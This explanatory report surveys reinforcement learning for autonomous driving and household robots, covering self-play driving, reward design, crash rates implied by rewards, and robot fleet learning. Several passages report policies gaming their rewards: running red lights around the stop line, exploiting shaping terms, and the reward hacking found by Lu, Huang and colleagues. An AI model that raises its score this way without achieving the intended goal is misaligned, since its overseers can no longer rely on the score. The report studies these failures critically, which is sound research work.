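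Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks: CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and nuPlan and Waymax, both built on recorded traffic. It beat the best earlier system on each, although those systems had been tailored to their benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault, since most of the rest involved simulated cars swerving into the policy's car or scenes that began with a collision under way. The team was assessing its own policy, but it also released videos of the failures.

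In the most quoted result, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. This shouldn't be compared directly with the average for American drivers, which is about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. For this test the team set every road user to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances, so the figure measures how the policy drives among careful copies of itself. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to detect them in camera images.

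A team in Estonia has since trained policies with this approach on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to deploy them in a real car (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). On CARLA's main test routes, their two policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They often took a wrong turn or got stuck, and sometimes ran red lights by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, where the reward contained no penalty.

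This is weak evidence against Gigaflow's result. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, had never trained on CARLA's maps, and practised for 57 and 630 simulated years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The better of the two still hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Avoiding collisions was the easiest thing to learn through self-play, but the training gave the policy no reason to stop at an empty junction because a sign required it.

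Copies of one network can also settle on habits that work only among themselves, such as who goes first through a narrow gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call these "alien driving conventions" in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. To prevent this, they add an imitation term to self-play, much as Lu and colleagues did with ordinary RL, but use only 30 minutes of human driving. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers they hadn't trained on, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a related method that rewards the policy for behaving as a large model of human traffic predicts.

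The other gap, between simulator coordinates and camera images, is narrowing too. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) renders a camera-like view for each car at 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. Running RL directly on a large image-based network still took too much computing, so the project also uses a self-play version of DAgger. After some adaptation of its perception, the policy drove robustly on benchmarks that use real-world sensor data, though these don't test it in a real car.

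### Reinforcement learning for large driving models

Much of the work in 2026 has gone into adding RL to driving VLAs already trained by imitation. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chipmaker Qualcomm, began with a model that plans a path and a speed and had been trained on 3.1 million samples of expert driving. The team froze the model's image and language networks and used RL to train a small addition that shifts the planned path sideways or changes the speed, within fixed limits. Training took about six days, with 64 copies of CARLA running in parallel.

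On a benchmark of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations, the imitation-trained model completed none successfully. Adding RL raised its success rate to 25%, a large gain, but it still failed on most routes.

RL made little difference on another benchmark, where routes average only 150 metres and contain one dangerous situation each. The RL-trained policy had a success rate of 68.2%, compared with 67.3% for an imitation-trained system built on the same language model. This is consistent with compounding error, since a short route ends before small mistakes can add up, but the long routes also contain more hazards. The RL-trained policy was better at giving way but worse at obeying traffic signs, scoring 67.9% against 82.5%.

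Further training can make a driving policy less safe if the policy's actions don't change what happens next in the training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares this open-loop training with closed-loop training, in which the actions do change what happens next. The driving model AutoVLA got safely through a set of difficult encounters 60% of the time at the start, 23% after open-loop training, and 79% after two rounds of closed-loop training. Another model, ReCogDrive, improved from 15% to 43% with open-loop training, but reached 86% with closed-loop training.

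Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use RL to train a correction to an existing driving policy. They estimate one set of states from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely, and another from which it would eventually crash but could still be rescued. The correction acts only in the second set and steers the car back into the first. In 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, it cut safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved how the policy drove otherwise. Guan and Li say the method guarantees safety after any disturbance the car can recover from. But their proof assumes that both sets are known exactly, and the working system estimates them with neural networks, so the 48% reduction is a better measure of its safety benefit.

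### One network or several parts

Tesla and Wayve train a single network to turn sensor data into driving, while Waymo keeps the parts of its system separate. Each side says its design is the safer way to reach full autonomy, and they disagree mainly about debugging, scale and verification.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told a conference that the company used to have an explicit, modular system because it was "so much easier to debug". Understanding AI reports that Tesla gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult". According to the Tesla news site Teslarati, his example was a car having to judge whether animals on the road are about to cross or will stay put. Nobody has a good formula for that judgement, but a network can learn it from video. Tesla has built tools to make its network easier to inspect, including one that reconstructs the scene around the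 car in 3D.

If a Waymo car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether the sensor-fusion encoder detected an object that wasn't there. But the car's components also pass each other learned embeddings, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and a fault there can go unnoticed, as it can inside a single network.

The argument for scale is that one general network improves with more data and transfers to new places. Tesla says its customers' cars supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. There is some evidence that Wayve's approach transfers. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that the system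 approached its British performance on American roads after 500 hours of American data, and Kendall told Microsoft that it took four months to get a new Nissan driving around Tokyo. Both results come from Wayve itself, and neither involved cars with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo replies that the early progress is misleading. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a monolithic design makes it "very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its safety bar.

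Waymo's case is strongest on verification. A company that removes the driver has to show that the car is safe, and Waymo can test separately whether its encoder finds pedestrians and whether its decoder yields to them. A company that uses a single network has to get its evidence mostly from driving the whole system, in simulation or on the road. Elluswamy seems to agree that verifying such a system is hard. A summary of his talk by Merritt, a commentator who follows Tesla, lists evaluation as the hardest challenge, because models that do well on recorded data may fail in the real world.

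The gap between the designs is probably smaller than either side's marketing implies. Understanding AI notes that without its sensor-fusion encoder, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's, and that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has barely explained. The Robot Report quotes Wayve calling end-to-end AI "the industry's chosen path". That is true if the term means training all the parts together, which Waymo also does. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says there is no consensus yet on whether the final system should be one component or a few. The companies' safety records can't show which design is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and human supervision.

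### Which companies say they use reinforcement learning

Waymo has documented its use of RL in the 2022 experiment and in its account of the inner loop, but it hasn't published the current algorithm or the full reward function.

Tesla claims to use RL. Merritt's summary of the Elluswamy talk lists RL among the uses of Tesla's learned simulator, which generates video for eight cameras at once and can insert a pedestrian or a car cutting in. A company statement reposted in the forum thread *AI driver learns in simulated environments* mentions "a very powerful reinforcement learning loop". Neither source gives a method, a reward or a measured improvement, so an outsider can't tell whether RL shapes most of a Tesla's driving or only refines it.

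Wayve began with RL. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Kendall recounts that the company's first demonstration was a car that learned to drive in a day, with a safety driver occasionally correcting it. Wayve has not disclosed what role RL plays in the product it now sells to carmakers. Alex Persin, who leads the company's pretraining, compares pretraining to the 16 or 17 years in which a person develops spatial awareness before taking perhaps 40 hours of driving lessons. The comparison doesn't show whether the training after that stage uses a reward.

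PlusAI (2026), which develops driverless trucks, says that it uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers millions of times and that a separate safety layer screens the paths its policy proposes. These claims also lack published results. More companies may soon be able to make similar claims, because the chipmaker Nvidia now offers AlpaGym, an open-source system for closed-loop RL, alongside its Alpamayo driving models (NVIDIA, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*).

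## How home robot policies are trained

Home robots usually learn to balance through RL in simulation and to handle objects from human demonstrations. Balance depends mostly on the robot's own weight, joints and motors, which engineers can simulate fairly well. Cloth, liquids and cardboard are much harder to simulate, so some developers improve object handling with RL on real robots.

### Balance learned in simulation

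According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the control system of the company's humanoids has three layers. System 2, the slowest, interprets the scene and an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", then passes on a goal as a list of numbers. System 1 combines that goal with images from the head and palm cameras, readings from fingertip touch sensors, and joint positions. It outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. System 0 turns these targets into motor commands that keep the robot balanced. It does this 1,000 times a second, so it can start reacting to a slipping foot before the next target arrives.

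Figure trained System 0 with RL, entirely in simulation. The company adapted over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to fit the robot's joints, then trained a fairly small network to reproduce the movements. This saved engineers from designing separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

The training used more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their physical properties at random, a technique called domain randomization. Figure doesn't list the properties, but developers commonly vary friction, the weight of body parts and the strength of the motors. If $\xi$ is one set of properties, drawn from a range $p$ that the developers choose, the training looks for the policy with the best average result:

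$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $J_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in a world with properties $\xi$. No simulated robot matches the real one exactly, but a policy that works across the whole range of $\xi$ will probably work on a real robot whose properties lie within that range. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well even if the robot falls over in a few unusual worlds. A freshly mopped kitchen floor may also be more slippery than any floor in the simulation.

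System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, not camera images. If it makes the robot step sideways to regain balance, it has no information about anyone standing there unless System 1 has already allowed for that person in its targets.

In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. It carried out 61 actions, including closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The announcement gives no count of falls or failed attempts. It also doesn't explain how Figure trained System 1, so outsiders can attribute the robot's balance to RL but not its handling of the dishes. A later version, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Figure's results as reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador,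 2026).

### Practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence has used RL to train robots to handle objects. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe its method, RECAP, and the resulting model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The company pre-trained the model, a VLA, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robots. For each new task, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of that task and then had it practise on real robots.

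During practice, the robot attempts the task and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert also watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, which adds examples of how to avoid or recover from mistakes. The software uses the mark to set the reward, which is −1 for every time step except the last. The reward for the last step is 0 after a success or a large negative number after a failure, so faster successes get higher totals.

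One mark at the end of a five-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. The researchers therefore train a second network, the value function, on all the attempts so far. From the camera images and the instruction, it predicts the total reward still to come, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how much better the next $N$ steps went than the value function had predicted:

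$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $V$ is the value function's prediction. During practice on a task, $N$ is 50, which is one second at the robot's rate of 50 commands a second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 2,000 more steps, so $V(o_t)$ is −2,000. The next 50 steps cost 50 points. If the robot smooths the shirt so well that only 1,900 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000, or 50. If it drops a sleeve and 2,100 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 2,100 + 2,000, or −150. (The real system rescales the values to between −1 and 0.)

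An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they let only about 10% qualify. Human corrections always get a positive label because the researchers assume that experts make good ones. Amin and colleagues admit that even experts don't correct consistently, so the robot may also learn from poor corrections.

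The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, by ordinary imitation, except that most examples include the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", so the policy learns what both kinds of movement look like. When the robot is working, its input always includes the positive label. The researchers can repeat the cycle, retraining from the original pre-trained model each time so that the policy doesn't drift.

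They can also exaggerate the effect of the label. If $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the policy without a label and $\pi(a \mid +, o)$ is the policy with the positive one, the sharpened policy is:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid +, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction is above 1 for movements that are more common in the good examples than in all the examples. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the policy with the positive label, and a higher $\beta$ favours those movements more strongly. But high values push the robot towards the edge of what its data covers, which Amin and colleagues warn can cause "overly aggressive motions". They used $\beta = 1$ by default.

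| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
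| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises if the robot fails less often or works faster. The gains in the table are relative to the same model before it practised on real robots. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

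The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for RL, because that practice included no human corrections. RECAP also had much higher throughput than two standard RL methods on the same task with the same data. The evidence is less clear from another experiment, in which the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and reached 97% success. The main text attributes this result to RL without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

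Much of the benefit was speed. A robot that takes 80 seconds per shirt instead of 120 folds 50% more shirts in the same time, but no more reliably. Nobody is worse off if it saves the time by hesitating less, but if it moves its arms 50% faster, they carry more than twice the energy into anything they hit, and the reward has no term for that energy.

### Learning from 96 robots

RECAP used a few hundred practice attempts per round on a handful of robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) had up to 96 robots practise at the same time with a shared policy. The team, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, wanted to find out whether robots could keep improving without further demonstrations or corrections from people.

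The team first fine-tuned a vision-language-action (VLA) model on human demonstrations, then on corrections from operators who took over when a robot went wrong. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back and watched for danger.

Successful attempts go into a shared store, which the software searches when an attempt fails. If a robot fails to push a charger into a socket, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It then looks for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. The policy learns by imitating successful actions, and it trains more often on those around the ten closest matches. When 16 robots packed phones into boxes, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

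This method has no value function, and the policy only copies recorded actions, so it looks like plain imitation. But because the robots are copying their own successes, it is closely related to RL:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = J(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_t)\;\middle|\;\text{success}\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the chance that a policy with network weights $\theta$ succeeds, and $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the change in the weights that raises this chance fastest. The average on the right is the change produced by imitating successful attempts. The two point in the same direction, so imitating successes has the same effect as RL with a reward of 1 for success. The match is exact only if the attempts come from the current policy, but the store also contains attempts by older versions.

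The team tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data:

| Task | Starting policy | RL on one robot | Adapted RECAP | Fleet method | Robots in fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Plug in a charger and put away the phone | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 16 |
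| Screw together a stool | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Pack a phone and accessories | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 96 |

These results don't show that the fleet method would beat the others with equal data. The single-robot RL baseline had 30 to 100 attempts per task. The team's version of RECAP had 48 to 559 new attempts, went through one round of improvement, and used a value function without the original's broad pre-training. The 96-robot run collected 9,834 attempts in a day. With only eight robots, the fleet method scored 70.8% on phone packing, slightly below the team's version of RECAP.

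Training with a small fleet could make the policy worse. On phone packing, success fell from 79.2% to 50.8% after training with four robots, and it passed the starting level only with 16. In all five tasks, the policy trained with the smallest fleet did worse than the starting policy, although the drops for flowers and T-shirts were small enough to be chance. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets got more practice in total, and the study can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more practice.

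A household robot that learned only from its own home would have data from just one robot. Yu and colleagues didn't test their fleet method with a single robot, but they did train single-robot policies on human corrections at the earlier stage. On stool assembly, success fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. They suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The policy might have done better on the robot that supplied its training data, but they didn't test it there.

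Other work suggests that value functions are still useful at this scale. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots, using a value function, the robots' own attempts and some human corrections. The policy averaged 95% success, and the largest gains were on tasks that take three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, where small errors have the most time to compound. The fleet study, by contrast, used a separate policy for each task.

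A home robot can't practise every chore in advance, and value functions may also help it with unfamiliar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared copying successful attempts with methods that train a network to score actions. Practice on a wide variety of tasks improved performance on new ones, and the gain was much larger with the scoring network.

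If operators wrongly mark sloppy attempts as successes in the shared experience, the next update can spread that behavior to every robot, including those that had not behaved that way before.

Faults are also frequent in a large fleet. During the 96-robot run, one occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes, although faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time. Running the policy on distant servers created a hazard. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted, a command based on the old scene could still arrive and move the arms. The team's software gives every restarted program a new identity and discards commands addressed to the old one. A company that runs home robots from a data centre would need a similar safeguard.

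### Trial and error near people

In a kitchen, a robot's failed attempt can break a glass or injure a child. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) cites safety risk as one reason large robot models can't rely on extensive trial and error.

Robots trained with the methods used so far explore cautiously. Amin and colleagues call RECAP's exploration "largely greedy", meaning the robot mostly does what already seems best. New behaviour comes from some randomness in its movements and from human takeovers. The single-robot baseline in the fleet study went further by limiting how far each arm joint could depart from the movement the original policy proposed. A robot that starts from human demonstrations and stays close to them won't flail, but such a limit doesn't restrict how hard the arm pushes or how close it comes to someone's face.

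Caution makes learning slower. Kong and colleagues found that a robot's attempts became more and more alike during RL in simulation, while its success rate levelled off too early. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. To add variety, they sort human demonstrations into six styles and have the robot try each one, so the variety comes from what people did. This is probably safer than adding random movement, but they measured only task success, not safety. In tests on real robots, their method folded clothes successfully in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 18 of 20 for an existing RL method.

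Practice also takes a lot of human work. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, and people had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. They could also stop a robot that was about to do damage. None of these studies reports training a robot in an occupied home, where some damage can't be undone and the owner may be asleep or at work. A company could have teleoperators watch instead, but each robot would still need part of someone's attention whenever it practises.

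What the robot learns also depends on what people count as success. Their criteria can treat some kinds of damage as failure. In the espresso task, an attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee, and in the flower task, it failed if the robot moved the vase more than two centimetres. But the published criteria don't mention contact with a person, and a single success-or-failure mark can't distinguish a near miss from a clean attempt. If a robot's elbow narrowly misses a mug and the robot then folds the shirt correctly, the attempt counts as a success, and a fast movement past the mug may even get a positive advantage label.

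RECAP also gives running out of time the same penalty as breaking something, so its value function isn't trained to rate breakage as worse. Treating all failures alike also makes published success rates hard to interpret. A robot that attempts ten chores a day with a 90% success rate fails about once a day, but its owner can't tell from that rate whether to expect unfinished laundry or a cracked plate.

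### What 1X discloses about NEO

1X has explained roughly how NEO chooses its movements. The company trained a video-generating model on web footage, then on first-person recordings of people, and finally on data from NEO itself. When the owner asks for something, the model starts from what NEO's cameras show and generates a video of what should happen next. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, works out the movements that would lead from one frame to the next. The weak point is that a convincing video can show something impossible, so 1X checks for errors such as teleporting objects.

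1X uses some reinforcement learning in training, but it isn't clear where. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said on an NVIDIA podcast that the company combines reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations and real-world data. He also argued that robots must "live and learn among us" to pick up habits such as being careful around a pet. He is right that a laboratory is a poor place to learn such habits, but if NEO learns them by trial and error, it will sometimes be careless around a real pet. Learning from people's demonstrations would avoid much of that risk.

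In a January press release, 1X (2026) announced that NEO could now collect its own data and master new skills without human operators. The company listed several tasks NEO had done with no earlier examples in its data, including ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. Both tasks could injure someone, since one involves a hot iron and the other contact with a person's head.

The press release doesn't specify a reward, any limits on what NEO may try unsupervised, or how often it fails.

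## What rewards leave out and how goals collide

RL needs a single score, so anyone who writes a reward for driving has to put a number on trade-offs that drivers never have to quantify, such as how many seconds to wait behind a cyclist to avoid a small risk.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward for driving should cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. Even progress is hard to define. If the reward is the share of the route covered, a taxi that drops every passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, though most people would much prefer the second. Breaking the law can cost money or lead to hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to measure these on a single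 scale. Braking late can frighten passengers even when it does no damage.

Knox and colleagues suggest converting every term in the reward into money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, and valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That would put the terms in the same unit, but someone would still have to choose a dollar value for frightening a passenger.

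### The crash rate implied by a reward

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car earns 100 points per kilometre and loses 400 for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, success scores 100, a crash halfway scores 50 − 400 = −350, and staying parked scores 0. If $q$ is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when:

$$(1-q)\,G_{\text{success}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

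$$q = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}} = \frac{100}{450} \approx 0.22$$

Here each $G$ is the total reward for that kind of trip. Driving scores better than staying parked as long as fewer than 22% of trips end in a crash. At 22%, the car completes an average of 3.5 trips for every one that ends in a crash halfway, so it crashes once every 4 km. Dividing the penalty by the points per kilometre also gives 4 km, because at that crash rate the points gained between crashes equal the penalty for one crash.

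At 100 points per kilometre, a crash penalty of 400 points cancels the reward for only 4 km of driving. The penalty would have to be about 83 million points to make driving worthwhile only for a car that achieves at least the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

A policy trained with the 400-point penalty may crash less often than every 4 km, because a completed trip still scores more than a crash. Training therefore favours avoiding crashes wherever the policy can do so with little loss of progress. The weights matter when safety and progress conflict. In a shift of fixed length, a car that waits ten seconds at a junction instead of travelling at 36 km/h loses 100 metres, or 10 points. Pulling out into a gap then scores better on average than waiting if the chance of a crash is below 2.5%.

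### What published rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on real rewards. They collected 19 papers on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the rest of the problem, so Knox and colleagues asked the researchers for the missing details.

Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between crashing halfway and never setting out, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. The original reward for the CARLA simulator gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful one-kilometre trip scores 1,003, a crash halfway scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. Under this reward, a crash lowers the score mainly because the car earns no points for the rest of the route.

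The other two rewards did put the crash last. One, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision, which works out at a tolerable crash every 0.11 km. The strictest came from LeTS-Drive, a project on driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes, and $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. At the car's average speed of 1.35 m/s, the collision alone costs about 2,326 points. A successful trip then scores about −31, standing still until the two-minute limit scores −120, and a crash halfway scores −2,342:

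$$q = \frac{-31 + 120}{-31 + 2342} \approx 0.038$$

That is one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, or about one per kilometre. (The paper's appendix gives −516 for the crash, apparently by mistake, since its final answer is consistent only with −2,342.) Even under this reward, a car would still be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

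These were research projects in simulation, one of them in a racing game, and nobody was about to use the policies on a road. Knox and colleagues also had to assume the length of many trips, and they ignored discounting. But the results fall so far short of human standards that other reasonable assumptions are unlikely to make them acceptable.

Developers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. Early in training the policy crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a policy already trained by imitation to drive well, or raise the penalty to its true value as the driving improves.

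In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward covered driving habits as well as outcomes, a practice called reward shaping. Typical examples are bonuses for staying in the middle of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Shaping speeds up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the car stuck to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line, because its reward encouraged it to.

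There is a safer way to give hints. The designer assigns each state a value $\Phi$, such as minus the distance still to go, and adds only the change in that value to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before an action, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a car that drives in a circle gains points as it approaches its destination and loses the same number as it moves away. If the bonus applied only to the approach, the car could collect it forever without arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had this guarantee.

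### Ranking goals instead of adding them up

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers paid too little attention to designing rewards and still had trouble resolving conflicts between goals. Many adjust the reward until the policy looks right. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done this. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same process on a simulated highway. A large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. After the team reduced it, the cars eventually learned to change lanes to avoid trouble, but then kept switching between empty lanes, so the team added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. Each change fixed a fault the team had just seen, which gives little assurance about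 faults nobody has seen yet.

Hand-written reward terms also miss things that human drivers do without thinking. *PerlAD* (2026) trained a policy with rewards for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and making progress, plus an auxiliary distance term. Without the distance term, the policy could still drive but was worse at behaviour the other terms didn't fully cover, such as obeying traffic signs.

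*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks the goals instead of summing them. Safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) comes first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A network estimates the future reward of each possible action separately for each goal. The software discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, compares the rest on risk, and continues down the list, so a more comfortable ride can't make up for a collision.

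Applied strictly, this ranking would make the car give up any amount of progress for a tiny gain in clearance, so it might never move. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore treat two actions as equal on a goal if their scores differ by less than a set tolerance. This brings back part of the original problem, since someone has to decide how large a difference in safety to ignore.

They tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, a standard method trained on a weighted sum collided in 54% of trials and the ranked method in 35%. In the lightest traffic, the rates were 25% and 17.5%. The improvement is real, but a car that crashes in about a third of its trials in dense traffic is far from usable. A variant that applied the ranking only when choosing actions, and not during training, collided slightly less often at all three traffic levels. The team still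 chose the version trained with the ranking as its best, apparently because it completed more crossings in the two denser settings, so even a project meant to put safety first had to weigh collisions against progress.

Companies may have better rewards than these, but without the full formulas outsiders can't calculate what crash rate they would accept.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

People can often recognise good driving without being able to write a formula for it. Preference-based methods make use of this by asking people to compare pairs of drives. A network then learns a score $R$ that fits their choices, usually with this model:

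$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If drive $A$ scores two points more than drive $B$, the model predicts that a person will prefer $A$ 88% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from recordings of experts. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the method needs a lot of high-quality data, generalises poorly and produces rewards that are hard to explain.

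A learned critic can detect differences that simple formulas miss. For example, a reward based on distance gives nearly the same score whether a pedestrian is standing on the pavement or stepping off it. *DriveVLM-RL* uses two existing models to tell such cases apart. One continuously compares the scene with written descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The other, a larger vision-language model, processes several frames in a row, but only when a detector finds something that could affect safety. The larger kind of model takes half a second to two seconds per answer, which is too slow for driving, so both are used only during training.

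In CARLA, this method reduced collision severity to 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the best similar method. The policy kept its collision rate low even without an explicit penalty for crashing. This is an advantage over rewards from which a policy can learn about danger only by crashing.

RL can amplify a critic's scoring errors. Suppose a critic badly overrates one path in 10,000. People checking it against recorded drives may never notice. But during RL the policy tries millions of paths, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including those the critic overrates. If developers remove a vision-language model after training, its hallucinations can't steer the car directly, but its errors may already have shaped the policy.

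Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, found two such weaknesses in a score based on human ratings. The team, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two universities, used a public Waymo dataset in which people had rated up to three possible paths per scene. The standard score compares the policy's planned path with the rated ones at three and five seconds ahead and keeps the best match. A plan could therefore swerve at four seconds without lowering its score, as long as it was back in place at five. The policy could also learn to aim for whichever highly rated path was easiest to match. For training, the team checked the plan at every second from one to five and blended all the rated paths, using weights that the policy couldn't influence.

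The policy's score on 100 held-out scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21 with these changes and training on eight kinds of manoeuvre in every scene. The team chose the best version of the policy by its score on those same scenes, so 8.21 is probably somewhat too high. In another run, the team trained the policy only on the manoeuvre that a classifier predicted for each scene. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its held-out score fell from a peak of 7.86. Lu, Huang and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. It could also be ordinary overfitting, since there were only 338 training sequences.

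Checking every second barely changed the held-out score by itself, from 7.99 without the extra checks to 7.97 with them. But the test still scored only the three- and five-second points, so it couldn't detect any improvement in between. A flaw shared by the training score and the test score can go unnoticed for the same reason.

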